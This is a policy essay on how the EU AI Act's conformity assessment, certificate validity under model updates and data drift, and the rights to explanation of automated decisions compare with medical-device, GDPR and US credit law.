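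The 2026 amendment adopts part of this approach by having the Commission choose the assessor for some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but this probably matters less than who assigns the work, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The amendment doesn't require random assignment or back-checks. The Commission could try both at little cost because few systems fall into this group.

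### The PIP breast implants

Better incentives don't help much against a company that deceives an honest assessor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants until 2010, when French inspectors found that it had filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. At least 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's employees hid the industrial gel beforehand. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the business records during those visits.

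In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the law at the time, notified bodies had to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Medical Devices Regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product.

An AI provider could commit a similar fraud by having one model assessed and selling another. Assessors can detect this more easily in software than in silicone. A notified body can compute a hash of the model it tested and later compare it with the hash of the model in a customer's product. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Many AI systems run only on the provider's servers, where outsiders can't inspect the files. But an assessor can open an account under another name, submit test cases, and compare the answers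 with the approved version's.

It is much harder to catch a provider that shows the assessor a clean data set and trains the model on a different one. The assessor could retrain the model on the data it was shown and check whether the result is similar, but this is expensive for a large model, and two training runs on the same data never match exactly. The nearest equivalent to PIP's purchase invoices would be the licences, payments to data labellers and file dates that record where the data came from.

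Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows further tests, but it doesn't require any audit to be unannounced. The maker of an insulin pump will get surprise audits because medical device law requires them, while the maker of a face-recognition camera may not. The EU learned from hard experience that surprise audits are needed, and it is odd that the legislators didn't apply that lesson to AI.

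### How many assessors, and how soon?

The AI Act had no notified bodies in December 2025 and may not have any for some time. Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies for medical devices, warned shortly before the 2026 amendment was adopted that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. The EU and the member states first had to pass implementing rules. Member states were also supposed to name the responsible authorities early on, according to the Future of Life Institute's tracker of national plans. But some were late in appointing the authorities that designate assessors for medical AI, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

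Medical devices give some idea of how long the next steps may take. Bodies could apply for designation under the Medical Devices Regulation from November 2017, and the first was designated 14 months later, in January 2019. If AI designations start in early 2027 and take as long, the first will come in spring 2028. By then the rules for face recognition will have applied for several months, and medical device makers will have only a few months left before theirs apply in August. The assessments themselves will take additional time, and they already take up to 18 months for some medical devices.

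The medical device rules also show that a shortage of assessors can weaken a law as well as delay products, because legislators would rather postpone requirements than let products run out. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. Legislators feared that hospitals would run out of safe and familiar devices, so in 2023 they extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. They have already postponed the AI Act once, partly because of a shortage of assessors.

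The 2026 amendment is meant to speed up designation. A body that already assesses products such as medical devices can reuse its existing documents. It can submit a single application for both the product law and the AI Act and go through one joint assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body with designations under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

The amendment also lets bodies already notified under the product laws check AI requirements before they obtain an AI designation. They can do so for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if an authority has already verified their independence and competence, including in AI. They must apply for a full designation by 28 January 2028. The AI requirements for products apply only from August 2028, six months after the 18 months end, so the arrangement helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. It is unclear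 whether a body that has applied and is still waiting can continue these checks after January 2028. Unless the Commission confirms that it can, the arrangement could lapse just before most manufacturers need it.

Face recognition has no such arrangement, because no product law has created biometric assessors. If the standards are also late, a company with a new system would need a notified body that doesn't exist. Team-NB adds that missing standards make each assessment more complex, so the delay sends more providers to notified bodies and slows those bodies down.

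Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants legislators to check how many assessors are available before they set a deadline, and to allow time to accredit more. This is sensible, although an industry that dislikes a law could use such a check to delay it indefinitely. A fairer version would make member states commit to a designation date as well.

### Britain's plan to certify people

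Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and wants to build an AI assurance profession instead. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) set out the plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The government had earlier counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, of which only 84 specialised in it, and buyers had no good way to tell which were competent. The department decided to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later lead to certifying or registering individual practitioners. It considered accrediting the firms, but judged that standards and methods were still too immature. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

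Qualifying individual specialists before accrediting firms has an advantage while methods are changing quickly. An accreditor has to judge a firm's procedures against a fixed standard, but a good specialist can notice that a test's photographs were badly chosen even if no standard mentions it. European notified bodies will also need to hire such specialists, so a recognised qualification would be useful in both systems.

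The plan does less to make assessors independent. Accountants have had exams and codes of ethics for more than a century, yet Arthur Andersen still approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company. The British scheme is also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad report can hire someone outside the profession, or nobody at all. Certified practitioners will have much influence only if regulators, insurers or large customers require companies to use them.

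### Recognition across borders

A company that sells in several countries would like one assessment to count in all of them, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that are still unsure which rules to follow and which assessors should check them. The paper cites databases of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations.

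Accreditation bodies have long had agreements to accept one another's work. Two worldwide associations, one for laboratories and inspection and one for certifiers, merged in January 2026 to form Global Accreditation Cooperation, which is combining their agreements. European Accreditation, the association that publishes the preferred standards, has renewed a cooperation agreement with the Standards Council of Canada. Such agreements allow a buyer in Germany to have some confidence in an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited Canadian certifier.

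They don't give the certificate any legal effect under the AI Act. Article 39 lets foreign bodies act as notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. Such agreements depend on politics as well as competence. Switzerland had one for medical devices, but the EU declined to update it in 2021 during a wider dispute over their relations. Although their devices were no less safe, Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative inside the EU.

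Many countries also have little to recognise yet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Chinese and European researchers, compares how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of the most advanced AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. The comparison uses only public information and doesn't count laboratories or certifiers, so it is weak evidence about conformity assessment. But it fits the experience of European countries, which found it easier to pass a law than to find people who can check compliance.

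The EU is revising the general framework behind its product laws. According to the European Parliament (2026), the Commission planned to combine this revision with new rules on standardisation and market surveillance in a single European Product Act, with proposals due in the third quarter of 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft with central enforcement and a fee to fund market surveillance.

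The Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) lists updated assessment procedures, more transparent notified bodies and stronger oversight of them among the options under discussion. The consumer group ANEC (2026) also made the oversight, accountability and competence of notified bodies one of its main topics. The accreditors want to keep the core of the present accreditation law, and the problems AI raises do not require abandoning it. Back-checks, unannounced audits and central payment could be added to the existing chain of accreditation and assessment.

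But the revision won't change assessment procedures quickly. Jacobs and colleagues point out that new versions of the standard modules take effect only when legislators write them into each product law, and that legislators can change them again in the process. Changes to the accreditation law would apply immediately, so if the EU wants better checks on assessors by August 2028, it should start with what accreditors require of them.

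## How can a certificate stay valid when the system changes?

A certificate for a lift's safety gear covers a design. Gear built to the same drawings will grip in much the same way, so the notified body needs to reassess it only if the manufacturer changes the drawings. According to the journal article *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, approval of medical devices and AI software has traditionally relied on a similar assumption that the product will not change after approval. AI systems, however, often do change. Regulators have workable rules for changes that a provider plans or makes, but much weaker rules for a system whose performance declines without anyone modifying it.

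### Four kinds of change

A tool that ranks CVs can change in several ways. The provider may retrain it, for instance every year on the latest applications. The tool may keep learning in use, adjusting its weights whenever a recruiter accepts or rejects a candidate it suggested. The world may also come to differ from the training data. For example, if most applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot, good prose will no longer reveal much about the applicant. And if the tool runs on another company's language model, that company may replace the model with a newer version.

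Some changes are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of an employer who lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through settings that the vendor provides. The code and the training data stay the same, but the proportions of men and women on the shortlist may change.

### How accuracy can fall while the weights stay the same

Suppose a notified body certifies software that sorts photographs of skin lesions into harmless and suspicious. The software is right 95 per cent of the time in the test, but it does better on photographs from clinic cameras than on those from patients' phones. A year later, the clinics have moved many appointments online, and far more of the photographs come from phones.

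| Source of photograph | Accuracy | Share in the test | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic camera | 97% | 90% | 60% |
| Patient's phone | 77% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | | 95% | 89% |

Overall accuracy, weighted by the share of each kind of photograph, was 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95 per cent in the test and 0.6 × 97 + 0.4 × 77 = 89 per cent a year later. The share of wrong answers has more than doubled, from 5 to 11 per cent, although the software is as good at each kind of photograph as before. An inspector who checked only that the clinics were running the certified model would find nothing wrong.

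*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from a widely used sepsis warning system in the three weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases in 2020. Alerts rose by 43 per cent, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker, but one hospital had so many spurious alerts that it switched the system off.

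Slower drift is also common. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on data from health care, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. The models' quality declined over time in 91 per cent of cases.

Drift in a model's performance can show up on one measure and not on another. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models of kidney injury from admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated the risk itself. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this. The neural network held up better than the regression models, so drift is a problem for learned models in general, not just neural networks.

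### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The rule applies even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system.

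Schnurr notes that under the Commission's general guide to product law, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a change leaves unaffected when reassessing a changed product. This helps less with a neural network, since retraining can affect any part of its behaviour.

Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. That is probably a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the new provider, with all of a provider's duties. In such cases, the European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act requires the original provider to give help that includes technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

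Whether the retailer needs a new assessment is less clear if it only extends the tool to every job it advertises, or retrains it on the last twelve months of applications. AESIA gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Those changes are easy to recognise, but the effect of retraining can be small or large. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria, numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, as regulators have already done for medical device software. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

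Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, including one it discovers only afterwards. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment, and it has an incentive to call the change routine.

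Providers also choose how broadly to define the system in the first assessment, which affects whether later changes require a new one. A definition that covers every job and every source of data would avoid many later assessments. The provider should then have to show that the tool works for all of them, but under internal control nobody outside the company checks whether it has done so.

Article 43(4) doesn't cover drift at all. When patients start sending more phone photographs, the clinics' images have changed but the system has not.

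### Changes agreed in advance

Both the EU and the United States let a company get approval for certain changes before it makes them. Under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The Act gives little detail on how a provider should set or test those limits.

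The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has developed the idea further. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application and later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

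- a description of the specific changes and the performance that each should achieve
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

A plan can cover both manual and automatic updates. The maker of the skin-lesion software, for example, could plan to retrain it on more phone photographs. The protocol might require at least 90 per cent accuracy on 1,000 new phone photographs from clinics that supplied no training data, and a drop of no more than one percentage point on clinic photographs. A retrained model that scored 91 per cent on phone photographs and 97 per cent on clinic photographs could go straight to users, but one that scored 88 per cent on phone photographs could not. If the company released it anyway, the device would generally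 count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek its seizure. The FDA also recommends stating on the label that the device has a plan and what each update changed.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose lung fibrosis, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version did not perform worse than the previous one for particular subgroups.

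If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version's accuracy, ten updates could lower accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent and every one would pass. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent this for overall performance. But its subgroup check compared each update with the previous version, so a series of passing updates could still lower performance for one group.

American law has a similar safeguard for new devices. Many reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new one must be compared with the version from before any changes made under that plan, so a series of updates that the FDA never reviewed individually cannot become the new baseline.

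These plans suit retraining and controlled learning, but they cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. The manufacturer also runs the tests and judges the results, because the FDA reviews the method and not each update. Most manufacturers don't use these plans yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, about 17 per cent.

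### Audits, monitoring and incident reports

Surveillance audits under Annex VII can catch a company that stops following its procedures. The Act does not set how often they take place. For medical devices, AESIA reports annual audits and a full review every five years.

Suppose clinics send the skin-lesion software 1,000 photographs a month, and the shift to phones happens just after an annual audit. By the next audit, the software will have made about 720 more mistakes than its certified accuracy implied. The auditor may still miss the problem. If the auditor reruns the original test, the software will score 95 per cent again, because only a tenth of the photographs in that test came from phones.

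Providers that use internal control don't have these audits. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires only a one-time check of the quality management system and the monitoring plan. For hiring, credit and education tools, the main safeguard against drift is therefore post-market monitoring. The Act requires the provider of every high-risk system to do this by collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to hiring tools. In the United States, draft FDA guidance from 2025 also discusses monitoring plans to detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

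Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct diagnoses. A doctor may take a biopsy when the software calls a lesion suspicious, but usually nobody checks the lesions it calls harmless, so missed cancers can stay hidden for years. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 95 to 89 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the provider needs roughly 120 photographs with a confirmed diagnosis. To notice a fall to 94 per cent, it needs about 3,100. A large hospital group might collect that many in a few months, but a small clinic might never do so.

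Monitoring the inputs is faster. The provider can count phone photographs every day without waiting for a diagnosis, and predict the fall to 89 per cent from the original test results. But this works only for differences that the provider thought to record. If a new phone smooths skin in its pictures, the share of phone photographs stays the same while accuracy on them falls.

Incident reporting catches a different kind of failure, where somebody can trace the harm to the system. Providers must notify the authorities of serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, generally within 15 days. But a single missed melanoma looks like a mistake that any product with 95 per cent accuracy will sometimes make, so people can only tell that such mistakes have become more common by counting them together.

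When a notified body finds that a system no longer complies, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. Certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for the uses in Annex III. A provider that assessed its own hiring tool has no certificate, so a market surveillance authority would have to discover the problem and order the provider to correct or withdraw the tool.

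### When a supplier replaces the model

A provider that builds on another company's model may not know that its product has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of programs it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. A person could delete the marks, but a product that passed the code straight to another program would have stopped working.

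The provider's best protection is to control when it switches to a new version. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version and run its own tests on each new one before adopting it. Describing this procedure in the initial assessment would also give it a better argument that a routine switch is not a substantial modification. The Act requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and the provider could use this agreement to demand advance notice of updates. However, a small provider may have little bargaining power, and suppliers eventually retire old versions.

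The contract should also cover experiments. Companies often test a new model on randomly chosen users before releasing it. The Act has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. Unless the contract rules this out, a supplier could experiment on job applicants through a hiring tool without the tool's provider knowing.

Linked systems pose a harder problem. In another of Schnurr's examples, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Following an approved plan, the first provider recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A given score now means something different, so the ward system may miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though that system hasn't changed. Neither provider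 has made a substantial modification. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so it probably has to test the systems together after each update, and it needs the providers to tell it about updates in advance.

### Can certification be continuous?

Some researchers want to replace occasional audits with frequent automatic ones. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) adapts an approach from cloud computing in which software collects evidence at regular intervals to support a certificate.

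Several useful checks can run automatically. An assessor can test every new version on a hidden set of cases, which would catch harmful retraining, harmful learning in use and most bad updates from suppliers. This would not catch drift, because the test cases stay the same while the world changes. To detect drift, the assessor needs live data, such as the share of photographs taken on phones or how often doctors overrule the software. Accuracy is also easy to track where the right answer becomes known without extra work, as when a borrower repays a loan, although that can take years and does not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Automatic checks are unlikely to detect that a retailer has started using a hiring tool for promotions, or that recruiters approve its shortlists without reading them.

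If only the provider sees the results, continuous certification is no different from post-market monitoring. The assessor should hold the hidden test cases and receive the live data directly. Customers need less, perhaps the certificate's current status and a prompt warning when something goes wrong.

The hardest part is deciding what should trigger withdrawal. A monthly check with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm has a 46 per cent chance of raising at least one in a year (1 − 0.95^12). A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but take longer to detect real problems. It therefore makes sense for an alarm to start an investigation with a deadline, and for suspension to follow only if the provider can't explain or fix the result. Suspension can also harm people who depend on the system. A patient can't do without an insulin pump while engineers look for a fault, although recruiters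 can read CVs themselves for a month. Restoring the previous version helps after bad retraining or a bad supplier update, but not after drift.

The AI Act already allows a simpler measure, because Annex VII requires a certificate to state any conditions for its validity. A notified body could certify the skin-lesion software on condition that phones supply no more than 20 per cent of the photographs, which would keep its accuracy at 93 per cent or above if nothing else changed. The clinics could track this share, and the provider would have to act when it got too high. This would catch only the kinds of drift that somebody had thought to test for. Providers that assess themselves have no certificate to attach conditions to. They could state the same limits in their instructions for use, but legislators would have to require them to report when a customer exceeds those limits.

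## What explanation does the law require of an automated decision?

Certificates and monitoring concern how a system performs across thousands of cases, but a person refused by a bank cares about her own case. European and American law both entitle her to some account of the decision. Much of that law rests on the assumption that someone can trace the decision through written rules, so parts of it are hard to apply to neural networks. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, but it did not settle how much the explanation must contain.

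### Scoring a loan with a points table

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 points out of 100 on four items. Anna applies and gets 50.

| Item | Points on offer | Anna's file | Scored | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt repayments as a share of income | Under 20%: 30; 20–40%: 18; over 40%: 0 | 35% | 18 | 12 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 30; one: 15; more: 0 | One | 15 | 15 |
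| Time in present job | Five years or more: 20; two to five: 12; under two: 5 | 18 months | 5 | 15 |
| Savings | Over three months' income: 20; one to three: 12; less: 4 | Two months' income | 12 | 8 |

The bank can tell Anna which rule it applied (the pass mark of 60), where she lost each point, and what would have changed the result. Cutting her repayments to below 20 per cent of her income would have raised her score to 62. Another six months in her job would have raised it only to 57, and more savings only to 58, but the two together would have been enough.

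She can also use the table to contest the refusal. If the missed payment was a phone company's billing error, correcting it raises her score to 65, and the bank should lend to her under its own rule. She might find that the bank had misapplied a rule by counting her rent as a debt repayment. Or she could object to a rule itself, for instance because marking people down for being new to a job disadvantages women returning from maternity leave.

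Even here, the "main reason" for the refusal depends on the comparison, and different comparisons can give different but accurate answers. Measured against full marks, Anna lost as many points for her short time in her job as for the missed payment. But if applicants who only just pass average 7 points for time in the job and 27 for missed payments, she is 2 points short of them on the first and 12 short on the second, so her time in the job hardly matters.

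### Who needs the explanation?

Anna wants to know whether to challenge the refusal and what to change before she applies again. A court reviewing the decision must establish whether the bank's criteria are lawful and whether the bank actually applied them, which may require looking at other applicants' files.

A loan officer who can overrule the score needs to know when to distrust it. For example, the table has no item for a signed contract that will double Anna's salary next month, and an officer who can see the four items will notice this. The bank's engineers use explanations to find faults. If refusals jump in March, the engineers might discover that a data supplier has started to report weekly pay as monthly pay, which pushes nearly everyone's debts above 40 per cent of income.

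If a decision comes from a points table, one sheet of paper can explain it to all these people. If it comes from a neural network, a record of the network's internal signals may help an engineer but would mean nothing to Anna, and a sentence simple enough to help her may leave out what a court needs. It therefore matters who each legally required explanation is for.

### Two readings of the GDPR

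The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22, a company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

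The right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves, so lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR does not give people a right to an explanation of a particular automated decision. The European Parliament had wanted that right in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in a recital, which is not binding. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide information about automated decisions, but generally around the time they obtain the data. There is usually no decision to explain by then, so the information can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words and presumably means the same thing. On this reading, a bank would have to tell a rejected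 applicant roughly how it scores people, but not why it refused her.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Unlike the notices under Articles 13 and 14, a request under Article 15 can come after the decision, when there are specific reasons to give.

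### What the Court of Justice settled

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide who makes an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score. According to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a summary by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them.

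The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender had made a decision, Article 22 would have protected the loan applicant poorly, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the law firm Bristows in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it. But the judgment did not define "meaningful information", as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

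The Court did so in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court then asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. Together, these are essentially a points table with her results filled in. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its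 account.

The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result, though it did not adopt this list. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. It also compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word for "meaningful" stresses usefulness and the Romanian one stresses relevance, while the German and English words can also mean easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

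A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, and make clear which of the person's data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this duty, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result.

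This settles that the right exists, but parts of the narrower reading still hold. People have no general right to the full algorithm. The judgment also covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, so Anna might not be able to rely on it if a loan officer had genuinely reconsidered her file.

The Court's suggestion about changed data could also leave her poorly informed. The bank could truthfully write that it would have lent to her if her repayments had been below 20 per cent of her income. This would help her plan but would not mention the missed payment, the one entry she could have shown to be wrong. She has a separate right to see the data the bank holds, but she would have to guess which entries had lowered her score. A letter that listed every item on which she lost points would help her more and still be short.

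### Trade secrets

Credit agencies have often answered requests for explanations by claiming trade secrecy. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula secret under an older data protection law. Austrian law went further and generally denied people access to their data where that access would compromise a business secret.

The CJEU ruled in CK's case that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion for secret information. A company that claims secrecy cannot refuse all information on that ground. It must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

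This arrangement also helps with the Austrian court's concern that a company could send people an incorrect explanation. CK could not have learned from the agency's letter alone how it had actually rated her, but an authority with the formula and her data can repeat the calculation. The authority will need technical staff to do so, and somebody must complain first.

Explanations can reveal secrets gradually. Anna's table contains only 12 point values, so a competitor that collected a few dozen detailed refusal letters could reconstruct most of it. The same number of letters would reveal much less about a neural network with thousands of weights. A bank that uses such a network therefore has a weaker case for secrecy when an applicant asks only what would have changed her result.

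### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's rules on explanation also cover decisions in which people take part. They apply to lending because AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

Article 13 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too readily, and override it.

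A person may be able to interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it. A loan officer who sees a 31 per cent chance of default, for example, might be able to use the figure properly after learning that it covers the next two years and is less reliable for self-employed people. The provider's instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

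Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

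Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading a ranked list. The GDPR may not help the applicant, because a person made the decision, but Article 86 of the AI Act can. If the recruiter had other reasons, such as a missing qualification, the employer can easily state them. But if the recruiter simply followed the ranking, the main element of the decision is a number that the employer may be unable to explain. The employer would then depend on the provider, whose duty to help under Article 13 is vague.

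Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. An analysis from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may therefore be limited. It may add little in lending, where borrowers have a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments under both the GDPR and a 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 86 should matter more in hiring and education, where people often make the final decision.

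### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Austria's social ministry told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) that the right to an explanation in Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council have since made this uncertain with an amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. They delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14, and left Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, unchanged. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so Article 86, read alone, has applied since then.

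Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no lending system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

The bank has a better argument under Article 111(2), which exempts older systems whose design has not changed. The exemption frees "operators", meaning both deployers and providers, from nearly all of the Act. Every lending or hiring system now in use predates December 2027, so on a literal reading nobody can yet use Article 86 against a private company. An applicant could argue that legislators never meant the exemption to limit her right to an explanation, since the recital on it discusses providers that want to keep selling existing models, but the binding text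 favours the bank.

The right will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The same exemption could delay its effect for years after that where companies keep their old systems. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by publishing its interpretation, but only the courts can settle the question.

### American credit notices

American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. A notice stating only that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" would be illegal.

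The official commentary on Regulation B was written with points tables in mind. The reasons must be factors the lender scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. To choose them, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or for all applicants. The notice need not explain how a factor counted against her, so Anna's could list only "length of employment". She would learn less than the CJEU requires, though she could be more certain what the letter must contain.

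In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for their decisions even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The law firm WBK reports in *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the bureau withdrew several documents on credit refusals based on AI or complex models. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

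The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models. Applicants can also sue lenders directly, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lender that cannot state its reasons therefore still faces legal risk, though it has less cause to fear the federal regulator.

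### Which wording assumes readable rules?

None of these laws requires a lender to use written rules, but some of their wording is much easier to satisfy with them.

| Wording | Does it assume readable rules? |
|---|---|
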